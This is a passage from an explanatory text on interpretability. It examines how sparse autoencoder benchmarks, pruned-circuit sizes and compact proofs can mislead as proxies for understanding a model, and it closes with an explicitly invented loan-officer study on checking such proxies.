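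Suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE's dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red square". The SAE can reproduce the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with strengths of 1.2 for "red" and 1.6 for "square", or with a strength of 2 for "red square" alone. The sparsity penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first option and $2\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature. This sparser description is wrong if the model actually treats colour and shape as separate concepts.

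Papers on SAEs usually report two scores. One is the number of active features per token, written $L_0$. The other is the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovers,

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the SAE recovers 96% of the loss. That sounds close to perfect, but zeros are a very weak baseline. An increase of 0.3 in the loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct token falls by about a quarter.

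Loss recovered corresponds to a surrogate tree's fidelity, and $\lambda$ again sets how heavily size is penalised. The number of active features is like the length of one path through a tree, and the dictionary is like the whole tree. With 50 active features out of 65,000, a reader can study one token fairly easily, but nobody can read the entire dictionary.

This pair of scores can also be gamed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature. Its dictionary would list the activations themselves, much as a whole model was hidden behind one risk score in the lender's two-leaf tree.

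### Testing SAEs on other tasks

SAEBench is a set of eight evaluations. One is loss recovered. The other seven test whether the features are any use for something else.

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a feature predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a concept, such as a review's sentiment |
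| Feature absorption | Whether a feature has arbitrary gaps |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |

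The absorption test checks for a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. If an SAE has separate features for "pig" and "mammal", the word "pig" activates both. The SAE can activate only one by including the "mammal" information in the "pig" feature and using the "mammal" feature only for other mammals. This lowers $L_0$ without making the reconstruction worse, but a reader who takes the latter feature to mean "mammal" will wrongly expect it to activate on "pig".

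Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare them on Gemma-2-2B. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest strengths in each batch of tokens, recovered the most loss. The original design, with the penalty shown above, recovered the least. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the SAE to keep general concepts alongside specific ones. They came fifth of seven on this measure, but in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active features they did best on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP).

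The scores also moved in different directions when the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features. The loss-recovered and automated-interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A researcher who looked only at sparsity and reconstruction would have chosen a different design and missed the worse absorption in larger dictionaries.

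For these reasons Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. We can't learn much about an activation from an SAE that loses most of the information in it. But once the reconstruction is reasonably good, a small further improvement doesn't necessarily mean better features.

### Are the new evaluations any better?

Adding evaluations helps only if they measure something. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them, including a later version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of 5. Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench. The audit requires five properties of a good score:

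- It rises with the true quality of the SAE, where that is known.
- It rises as the SAE trains.
- It hardly changes when someone reruns it on the same SAE with a different random seed.
- It differs between SAEs by clearly more than it fluctuates for one SAE.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

To check the first property, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared each score with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. RAVEL and automated interpretability couldn't be checked this way because they need real text or a real model. Signal-to-noise in the table is the spread in a score between four quite different SAEs, divided by the score's fluctuation within each one's training run. Reconstruction error had a signal-to-noise of 14.

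| Evaluation | Variation on rerun | Rank correlation with true quality | Signal-to-noise | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | – | 5 to 7 | Report |
| Sparse probing | 0.3% to 1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Report |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.2% | – | 2.6 | Report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | – | 1.8 | Report |
| SCR | 3% to 7% | −0.64 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 3.9 | Avoid |
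| TPP | 3% to 39% | About 0 at the usual setting | 1.1 to 3.9 | Avoid |

TPP is barely usable at its usual setting, which deletes ten features. One standard SAE had an average score of 0.025 over five runs, and by Chanin's formula two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 for a comparison of single runs to be meaningful.

SCR is harder to judge. When it deleted ten features, its correlation with true quality was 0.65, about the same as sparse probing's. But it also scored a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

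Both scores also fell during training at the 500-deletion setting, which Chanin treats as proof that the scores are bad. That argument assumes that training improves the features, which is partly what the scores are supposed to test. If the sparsity penalty gradually merges or absorbs concepts, a falling score could be accurate. For SCR, the test with known features suggests that the score is flawed. For TPP with 500 deletions it's less clear, because the score correlated positively with how well the directions matched (0.60) but negatively with whether the features were active at the right times (−0.49).

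The approved evaluations are poor at detecting the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were two settings of sae-probes and the overall RAVEL score. On several scores, including SCR at its usual setting, a different version scored highest for each seed. The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP.

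In a control experiment that deserves more attention than the paper's main text gives it, Chanin shuffled the directions in a working SAE's dictionary. Each feature was still active on the same texts but pointed in an unrelated direction inside the model. A second control had random weights but the same number of active features.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
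|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Three of the four recommended evaluations gave the shuffled SAE nearly the same score as the intact one. They depend only on when features are active, so they can't test whether the directions are meaningful in the model. The two evaluations that Chanin rejects detected the damage. Reconstruction error would too, since adding up the wrong directions gives the wrong activation. A researcher who replaced the old scores with sae-probes alone would therefore lose a useful check.

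### Labelling features automatically

People can't label 65,000 features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In a typical version, a model receives up to 15 excerpts on which a feature was most active and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness". A second model gets the description and 100 new excerpts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The automated interpretability score is the share it gets right, and guessing would give about 0.5.

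This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the participant. It is practical to run on thousands of features, but the score depends on the second model's reading ability as well as on the feature. The score also doesn't show whether a person would find the description helpful.

A good description should also distinguish a feature from the others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined how often labels fail to do this, using 722 features of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels. As a result, 593 features (82.1%) shared their exact label with at least one other, and 101 features in 18 different parts of the two models were labelled "plural nouns". Picking out one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information,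 and a label supplied 6.65 on average, which leaves a reader with roughly seven candidates.

The 82.1% is not an estimate for SAEs in general, because nearly all the most common labels concern grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so the sample contains many closely related features. The sample also pools two models and many layers, and some repetition may just mean that a model represents the same concept at several layers. The count is slightly uncertain too. McCann gives a total of 722 features, but reports 470 for one model and 277 for the other, and the one duplicate the paper mentions doesn't explain the difference.

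People wrote all of these labels. McCann expects automated labels to collide at least as often but did not test this. Exact matches may well be rarer, because language models often write a whole sentence for each feature, but two differently worded sentences can be equally vague.

The usual score can't reveal the problem because it tests each feature separately. For example, one feature might be active on texts about chess openings and another on texts about chess endgames, with both labelled "chess". To test the first feature, the second model is given 50 excerpts about openings and 50 random ones. Few random excerpts mention chess, so it gets nearly all of them right. The same happens with the second feature, so both labels score close to 1 even though a reader couldn't use them to tell the features apart. McCann proves the extreme case, in which two features with the same label and identical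 activity on the test texts must get the same score.

McCann proposes testing a label against a feature's closest neighbours instead. The second model would compare a text that activates only the openings feature with one that activates only the endgames feature, and given the label "chess", it would do no better than guessing. This takes about 32 times as many queries, and McCann hasn't yet tried it. Another proposal, which needs fewer queries, divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, but a labelling system could easily avoid this penalty by changing a word.

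Part of the trouble comes from keeping labels short. Almost three quarters had three words or fewer. Their writers sometimes added notes, and features labelled "plural nouns" had notes such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts". Longer labels would have distinguished some of these features, so here too a more compact explanation can leave out what the reader needs.

### Interpreting a network that has learned nothing

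If these scores measure what a language model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE.

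Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random models with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Its scores were close to chance, so the labelling procedure doesn't give everything a high score.

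The difference between the control and the random models suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can detect this regularity. For example, one feature of an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and another on "trainers". Such features are easy to describe and predict, so their high scores are accurate. But the regularity comes from the text, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned something.

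Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random models do differ on one simple measure, the entropy of a feature's activity over different words. A feature active only on "papers" has zero entropy, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the control with random word vectors had it too, and an SAE trained to maximise entropy could learn features that make no sense.

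In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In their most successful baseline, the feature directions start out random and have to stay close to their initial values. With 160 active features, the descriptions for this baseline scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same design. In another design, the baseline explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the normal SAE.

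This baseline is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room for training to produce meaningful directions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, explained variance fell to 58%, and the RAVEL score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal SAE. On sparse probing, however, the frozen and normal SAEs both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

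Chanin's random control also scored clearly below the intact SAE on all six evaluations. The scores therefore respond to learning, but random weights can still score fairly high, reaching a sparse probing accuracy of 0.744.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed most of the rare ones, just as a surrogate tree with a size penalty describes common applicants better than unusual ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction with the right number of active features therefore doesn't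 guarantee that an SAE has learned the true features.

How serious this problem is in practice depends on how closely the artificial data resemble a real model. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, features occur independently, unlike concepts in language. Chanin's artificial data include related concepts, and the directions learned from them had an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.79 to their matched true features.

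### Why keep sparsity?

Sparsity is still a reasonable goal, because a person can look through 50 labelled active features but can do very little with 2,304 numbers that each respond to several things. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active features often helped interpretability, although reconstruction and some editing tasks benefited from more. They suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. Every SAE they tested also beat a classifier that used the same number of raw activation values, which suggests that SAEs gather concepts into fewer places.

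A harder test compares SAE features with a classifier that can use the whole activation. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary logistic regression did better than classifiers built on SAE features, even when training data were scarce or noisy. Logistic regression is therefore probably the better choice for detecting a known concept. SAEs may be more useful for finding unknown concepts, since logistic regression needs labelled examples. But none of the eight SAEBench evaluations tests whether a person can discover concepts with an SAE.

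The scores can also be improved. Using 113 data sets instead of 5 and choosing the classifier's settings more carefully cut the smallest reliable difference in single-feature probing from 0.035 to 0.004. Random baselines need no new theory. Korznikov and colleagues offer theirs as a routine check for new designs, and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. But a more precise score can still miss the same faults. Even with 113 data sets, sparse probing gave identical results for the intact dictionary and the shuffled one.

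## Is a smaller circuit a better understood one?

SAE features show what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how it turns those features into an output. To explain that, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, they claim, carries out a particular behaviour. They usually find one by pruning, switching off as many components as they can while the rest still performs the task. They then report the size of what remains, much as others report the number of leaves in a surrogate tree. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), for example, compares methods for finding circuits in image classifiers by how accurate the circuits are at each size, and highlights circuits about ten times sparser than those from the strongest competing method.

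### Training a model to have small circuits

In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They hoped that giving each neuron few connections would make it harder for a concept to be spread over many parts of the network.

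They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which kind opened it. In another, it decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch. A node is a single neuron or channel, where a channel is one of the numbers that the layers read and write. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. An algorithm then looks for the switch settings that minimise

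$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{task}}+\lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on. This looks like the objective for a surrogate tree, but with task performance in place of fidelity. Nothing in it compares the circuit with the full model, so a circuit scores well if it gets the right answers, however the full model gets them.

Finally, they adjust $k$ until the circuit's loss reaches a target of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. They also rescale the circuit's final outputs because pruned models are often badly calibrated, but admit that it's unclear whether this is principled.

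Gao and colleagues found that circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. A main chart in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), plots capability against "interpretability (pruned circuit size)". Gao and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability but call it "only a proxy" and say it doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word.

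The pruning removes nodes, but circuit size is measured in edges, which favours sparse models. If ten nodes each connect to the same ten others, a dense network has 100 edges. If each node keeps only two of those connections, there are 20. The sparser version is probably easier to trace, so counting edges is reasonable. But a 16-fold reduction in edges doesn't mean that the circuit has 16 times fewer nodes.

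### Three circuits explained by hand

Gao and colleagues also studied three circuits in detail, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

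The bracket circuit led to a testable prediction. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is nested inside another. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found this error even in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar capability made it too. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error.

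The researchers used the circuit to predict how the complete model would behave on new inputs, which is better evidence of understanding than the size of any circuit. But they picked the three circuits for their apparent simplicity and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The circuits also explain only some of what their components do. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections.

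For the other tasks, the evidence comes mainly from two tests. OpenAI calls the circuits sufficient because they still perform the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and necessary because the model fails without them. Passing both tests shows that a circuit contains important components, but a component can matter for different reasons in the full model and the pruned one.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input, and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues found even the first part much harder to pass than mean ablation. They still think mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unnatural activations should harm performance far more often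 than they help. That would be a good argument for a circuit chosen in advance, but the pruning algorithm searches an enormous number of combinations, so it can find the rare ones that help.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

An independent replication in early 2026 tested whether this happens. The critic trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. On the two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable.

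The critic then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name, instead of "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the "correct" word. The sensible version needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the real behaviour was easier to find. Still, a small circuit with a low loss does not by itself show that the model had the behaviour before pruning.

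Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pruning examples always named one man and one woman, so the right pronoun could be found by either of two rules, matching the first person's gender or choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. The critic pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. Someone who studied one of those circuits would expect the full model to fail where it succeeds, as happened with Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers.

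Individual components also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full model. In another case, an attention head attended to the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. The pruned model still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

Part of the trouble comes from normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the activations, so normalisation magnifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When the critic froze the rescaling at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing isn't a complete fix, because it made the circuits generalise more like the full model in one case but less like it in another.

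The critic concluded that researchers shouldn't aim only for smaller circuits with better task performance, because this can produce appealing but misleading explanations. For example, in the replication, the critic switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes.

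That choice also limits how far the results apply to OpenAI's circuits, which came from different models and tasks and used averages. The critic presents the findings as a problem with pruning, not with training sparse models. But the 16-fold comparison relies on pruning, so it needs repeating with a method that checks faithfulness. When *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at ICML in 2026, its abstract still said it validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

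### Testing sparse models in other ways

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) changed the pruning method to address several of these problems. Each circuit had to reproduce a full image classifier's decisions about one class, whether or not they were correct. Zhang limited how much normalisation could magnify the remaining nodes, and compared circuits only after trimming each one to the same level of agreement with its own model.

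Zhang tested whether removing weights from a trained model makes its circuits simpler. With 70% or 90% of the weights removed, the circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights as the dense model's. But they contained slightly more nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% of the total compared with 15.0% in the dense model. The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did. Without the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost more fidelity than those of the sparsest models, which could make the sparse circuits look smaller than they should.

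Zhang also tested the circuits on a measure that the search hadn't optimised. Pruning weights from the model harmed its performance on each class, so Zhang restored the weights inside that class's circuit to see if performance recovered. This undid 93% of the damage across classes for one pruning method, while restoring as many weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore locate much of what each class depends on, but they have thousands of nodes each, which is too many to read.

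These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Zhang removed weights after training instead of training the model to work without them. A network that is sparse during training may organise its computation differently. Zhang considers this a plausible explanation but didn't test it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether. They removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, the rule had to meet three conditions:

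- Putting the weight back only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the increase in loss.
- Putting it back everywhere else undoes at most 25%.
- The rule applies to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

On new text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably over ten separate samples, as did 9.6% from the critic's sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which agrees with the results of a single check on new text. The stricter ten-sample test roughly halved the rates for sparse models and nearly eliminated those for dense ones.

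This is the best evidence that sparse training makes a model easier to interpret, because the result of removing a single weight can't depend on a lucky combination of missing nodes. But most non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have roles that the rules can't express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters isn't the same as knowing what it computes.

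### Proving that an explanation is good enough

Testing a circuit under unfavourable combinations is another way to stop it from benefiting from lucky ones. If the nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant, switching off any subset of them should make little difference, even if an adversary chooses the subset. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) go further and assume the worst about everything an explanation leaves out. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

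They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all worked in much the same way, by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Each proof consists of a computation $C$ on a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for every model $M$ of this type,

$$C(M)\le \mathrm{accuracy}(M).$$

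Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, measured as the number of operations needed to compute $C(M)$, and by its tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. They need both measures because a one-line proof that accuracy is at least zero is short but has zero tightness, while running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes many operations.

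The table shows four of their 102 strategies. The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, a measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. The operation and parameter counts are rounded to powers of two.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
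| Use the model's structure to check simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with a cruder way to add up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The second strategy uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs built from them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third strategy gives an even shorter proof but a much weaker guarantee, because its explanation treats small effects as noise and the proof has to assume that they do as much harm as possible.

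A valid proof rules out one kind of unfaithfulness because its guarantee applies to the full model. The critic's nonsense circuit had a low loss by itself, but nobody could prove that the full model performs the nonsense task well unless it does. An explanation that omits something important can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the theorem. A proof about sentences with one man and one woman wouldn't show what the model does on sentences with two women. The guarantee also covers only the model's accuracy, not how it gets its answers. Running the model on every input, for example, gives a perfectly tight guarantee but doesn't explain how the model works.

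Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. Several of their proofs replace part of the attention calculation with a simpler approximation. Among proofs of the same type and length, guarantees tended to be tighter for models in which this approximation was more accurate. In the clearest case, the approximation's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

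A weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, though. The last two rows of the table use the same basic explanation with different mathematics, and the guarantee doubles. Small errors can compound when a proof has to use the worst case at every step. In some versions the guarantee fell to almost zero, although the actual errors were tiny. These transformers had only one layer, and the problem would probably get worse in larger networks.

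*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from any source. But it measures simplicity by how few operations a computer needs, much as Kohler and colleagues scored policies by computing time. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer parameters unexplained. The proofs taught them some details of the models, but they report no qualitatively new insights and didn't test whether other people understood the models better. A person can grasp "attend to the largest number and copy it" in a few seconds, while even the shortest proofs in the table take a computer about two million operations. An algorithm that searched for shorter proofs could reduce the number of operations without producing anything a person could read.

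## How can a proxy be checked before it is optimised?

Researchers have often optimised leaf counts, deletion scores and circuit sizes before anyone knew whether a better score meant a better explanation. An analyst can check this by running one experiment before optimising and another after. The study below and all its numbers are invented.

### A trial with loan officers

Suppose a bank's black-box model approves or refuses loans, and loan officers review its decisions. The analyst first writes down who will read the surrogate tree and what they will do with it. An officer will see the application, the model's decision and the tree, and then confirm or overturn the decision. A goal like "understand the model" is too vague, because no result could show that a tree had failed.

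Each officer reviews 40 past applications. A panel of senior staff has agreed that the black box got ten of them wrong. The officer's score is the average of the percentage of wrong decisions overturned and the percentage of right decisions confirmed. An officer who confirms every decision or overturns every decision scores 50.

The analyst wants to know whether leaf count predicts these scores for trees with 4 to 32 leaves. She uses a greedy algorithm to fit ten trees of each size to different samples of the data, so that she doesn't mistake the quirks of one tree for an effect of size. She recruits 600 officers and splits them into six groups of 100. One group gets no tree, and another gets trees with randomly chosen tests. Each leaf of these random trees shows the black box's most common output for the applicants who reach it.

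| Explanation | Fidelity | Officers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| Random tree, 8 leaves | 0.72 | 64 |
| Greedy tree, 4 leaves | 0.84 | 65 |
| Greedy tree, 8 leaves | 0.90 | 70 |
| Greedy tree, 16 leaves | 0.93 | 71 |
| Greedy tree, 32 leaves | 0.94 | 65 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each average has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4. The averages for 8 and 16 leaves are too close to tell apart, but both are clearly better than those for 4 and 32. Across the four sizes, the correlation between leaf count and average score is −0.24. An analyst who saw only that correlation might conclude that smaller trees are slightly better, although officers did just as badly with 4 leaves as with 32.

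The baselines change how she should read the other rows. Even a random tree raised the score by 4 points, so only 6 of the 10 points gained with the 8-leaf trees depend on what those trees show about the black box. The random tree perhaps helped by making officers look at the application more carefully; Buçinca and colleagues' participants also seemed to do better when they paid attention. The 4-leaf trees were hardly better than random ones. Their fidelity of 0.84 is only 0.14 higher than that of a single leaf that approves everyone, which would score 0.70 because the black box approves 70% of applicants.

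### Testing again after the search

The analyst now runs a slower algorithm that searches many thousands of trees. It finds one with 8 leaves and a fidelity of 0.93. The greedy algorithm needed 16 leaves to reach that fidelity. Based on the first experiment, officers should score about 70 with the 8-leaf tree.

She tests this on 200 new officers with new applications. The half given the old 8-leaf trees score 69, and the half given the optimised tree score 64. She finds that the optimised tree tests quantities like the average card balance over a year as a share of the credit limit, which officers have to work out from the file. The greedy trees mostly tested income, debt and years of employment, so a small tree was also easy to use. After the search, small size no longer meant ease of use, because a complicated ratio and a simple threshold both count as one test.

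Luck is another reason she needs new officers. Suppose she had tried eight equally good trees on 100 officers each and kept the one with the highest score. That score would be about 1.4 points too high on average, because she picked the largest of eight noisy numbers.

The analyst could have had an earlier warning from a score that is quick to compute and withheld from the search. For example, she could decide beforehand to count the calculations an officer has to do per application. If the count is 0.2 for the greedy trees and 1.8 for the optimised one, she knows before she recruits anyone that something has changed. The withheld score has to measure something different from the scores in the search. Zhou and Shah's extra scores did not, because they relied on the same altered text as the optimised ones. Once the analyst adds the number of calculations to the objective, she needs another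 score to withhold.

It is also useful to test the withheld score on random and trivial explanations. A tree with one leaf does well on this score because it needs no calculations, so the score is useful only alongside others. Chanin's shuffled dictionary exposed a similar weakness in several sparse autoencoder scores.

The analyst should report fidelity at every size she tried. Suppose the slower search reaches 0.88 with 4 leaves, 0.93 with 8, and 0.94 with both 16 and 32, which is four percentage points better than the greedy algorithm at 4 leaves but no better at 32. A paper that compared only the 4-leaf trees would greatly overstate how useful the slower search is to a bank whose officers can handle 16 leaves.

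### Should size be a limit or an objective?

The first experiment supports a limit of 16 leaves much better than it supports a penalty on every leaf. To justify the limit, the analyst only needs to know that officers do worse with larger trees. A penalty also assumes that removing any leaf is an improvement worth a fixed amount of fidelity, which is false here between 8 leaves and 4. The greedy trees have the same fidelities as those in the earlier size-penalty example, so a penalty of 0.02 per leaf would again select the 4-leaf tree, even though officers with that tree barely beat officers with a random one.

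An algorithm that maximises fidelity under a limit of 16 leaves will usually use all 16, even when 8 would do as well, and it can still use complex features, whose complexity the leaf count doesn't measure. The analyst can partly fix this by choosing the smaller tree whenever two trees within the limit have about the same fidelity. She also has to set a separate limit for each kind of reader.

A penalty makes more sense when each leaf adds a fairly constant burden, such as a second of reading time on every case. But the officers' scores already include the effects of both size and fidelity, since an unfaithful tree misleads them and a large one confuses them. The analyst can therefore pick the tested size with the best score. She needs a penalty only to guess about sizes she hasn't tested, where the guess is least reliable.

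### Putting readers into the search

Experiments like this take a lot of readers' time, so one might want to test only promising models. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this. It sets a minimum accuracy and then searches the models that meet it for the one people can work with fastest.

Formally, they look for the model $M$ that maximises $p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$. The first factor measures how well the model fits the data $X$, and is high for any model above an accuracy threshold. The second is the prior, a preference among models that doesn't depend on how well they fit. Researchers usually write the prior as a formula, for instance one that favours small trees. Here it comes from people, who see a model and an input and work out the model's output. If $\mathrm{RT}(x,M)$ is their average response time for input $x$ and $T$ is a cap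 on response times, the score for that input is

$$\mathrm{HIS}(x,M)=\max\big(0,\;T-\mathrm{RT}(x,M)\big),$$

and the prior is proportional to the average score over a sample of inputs.

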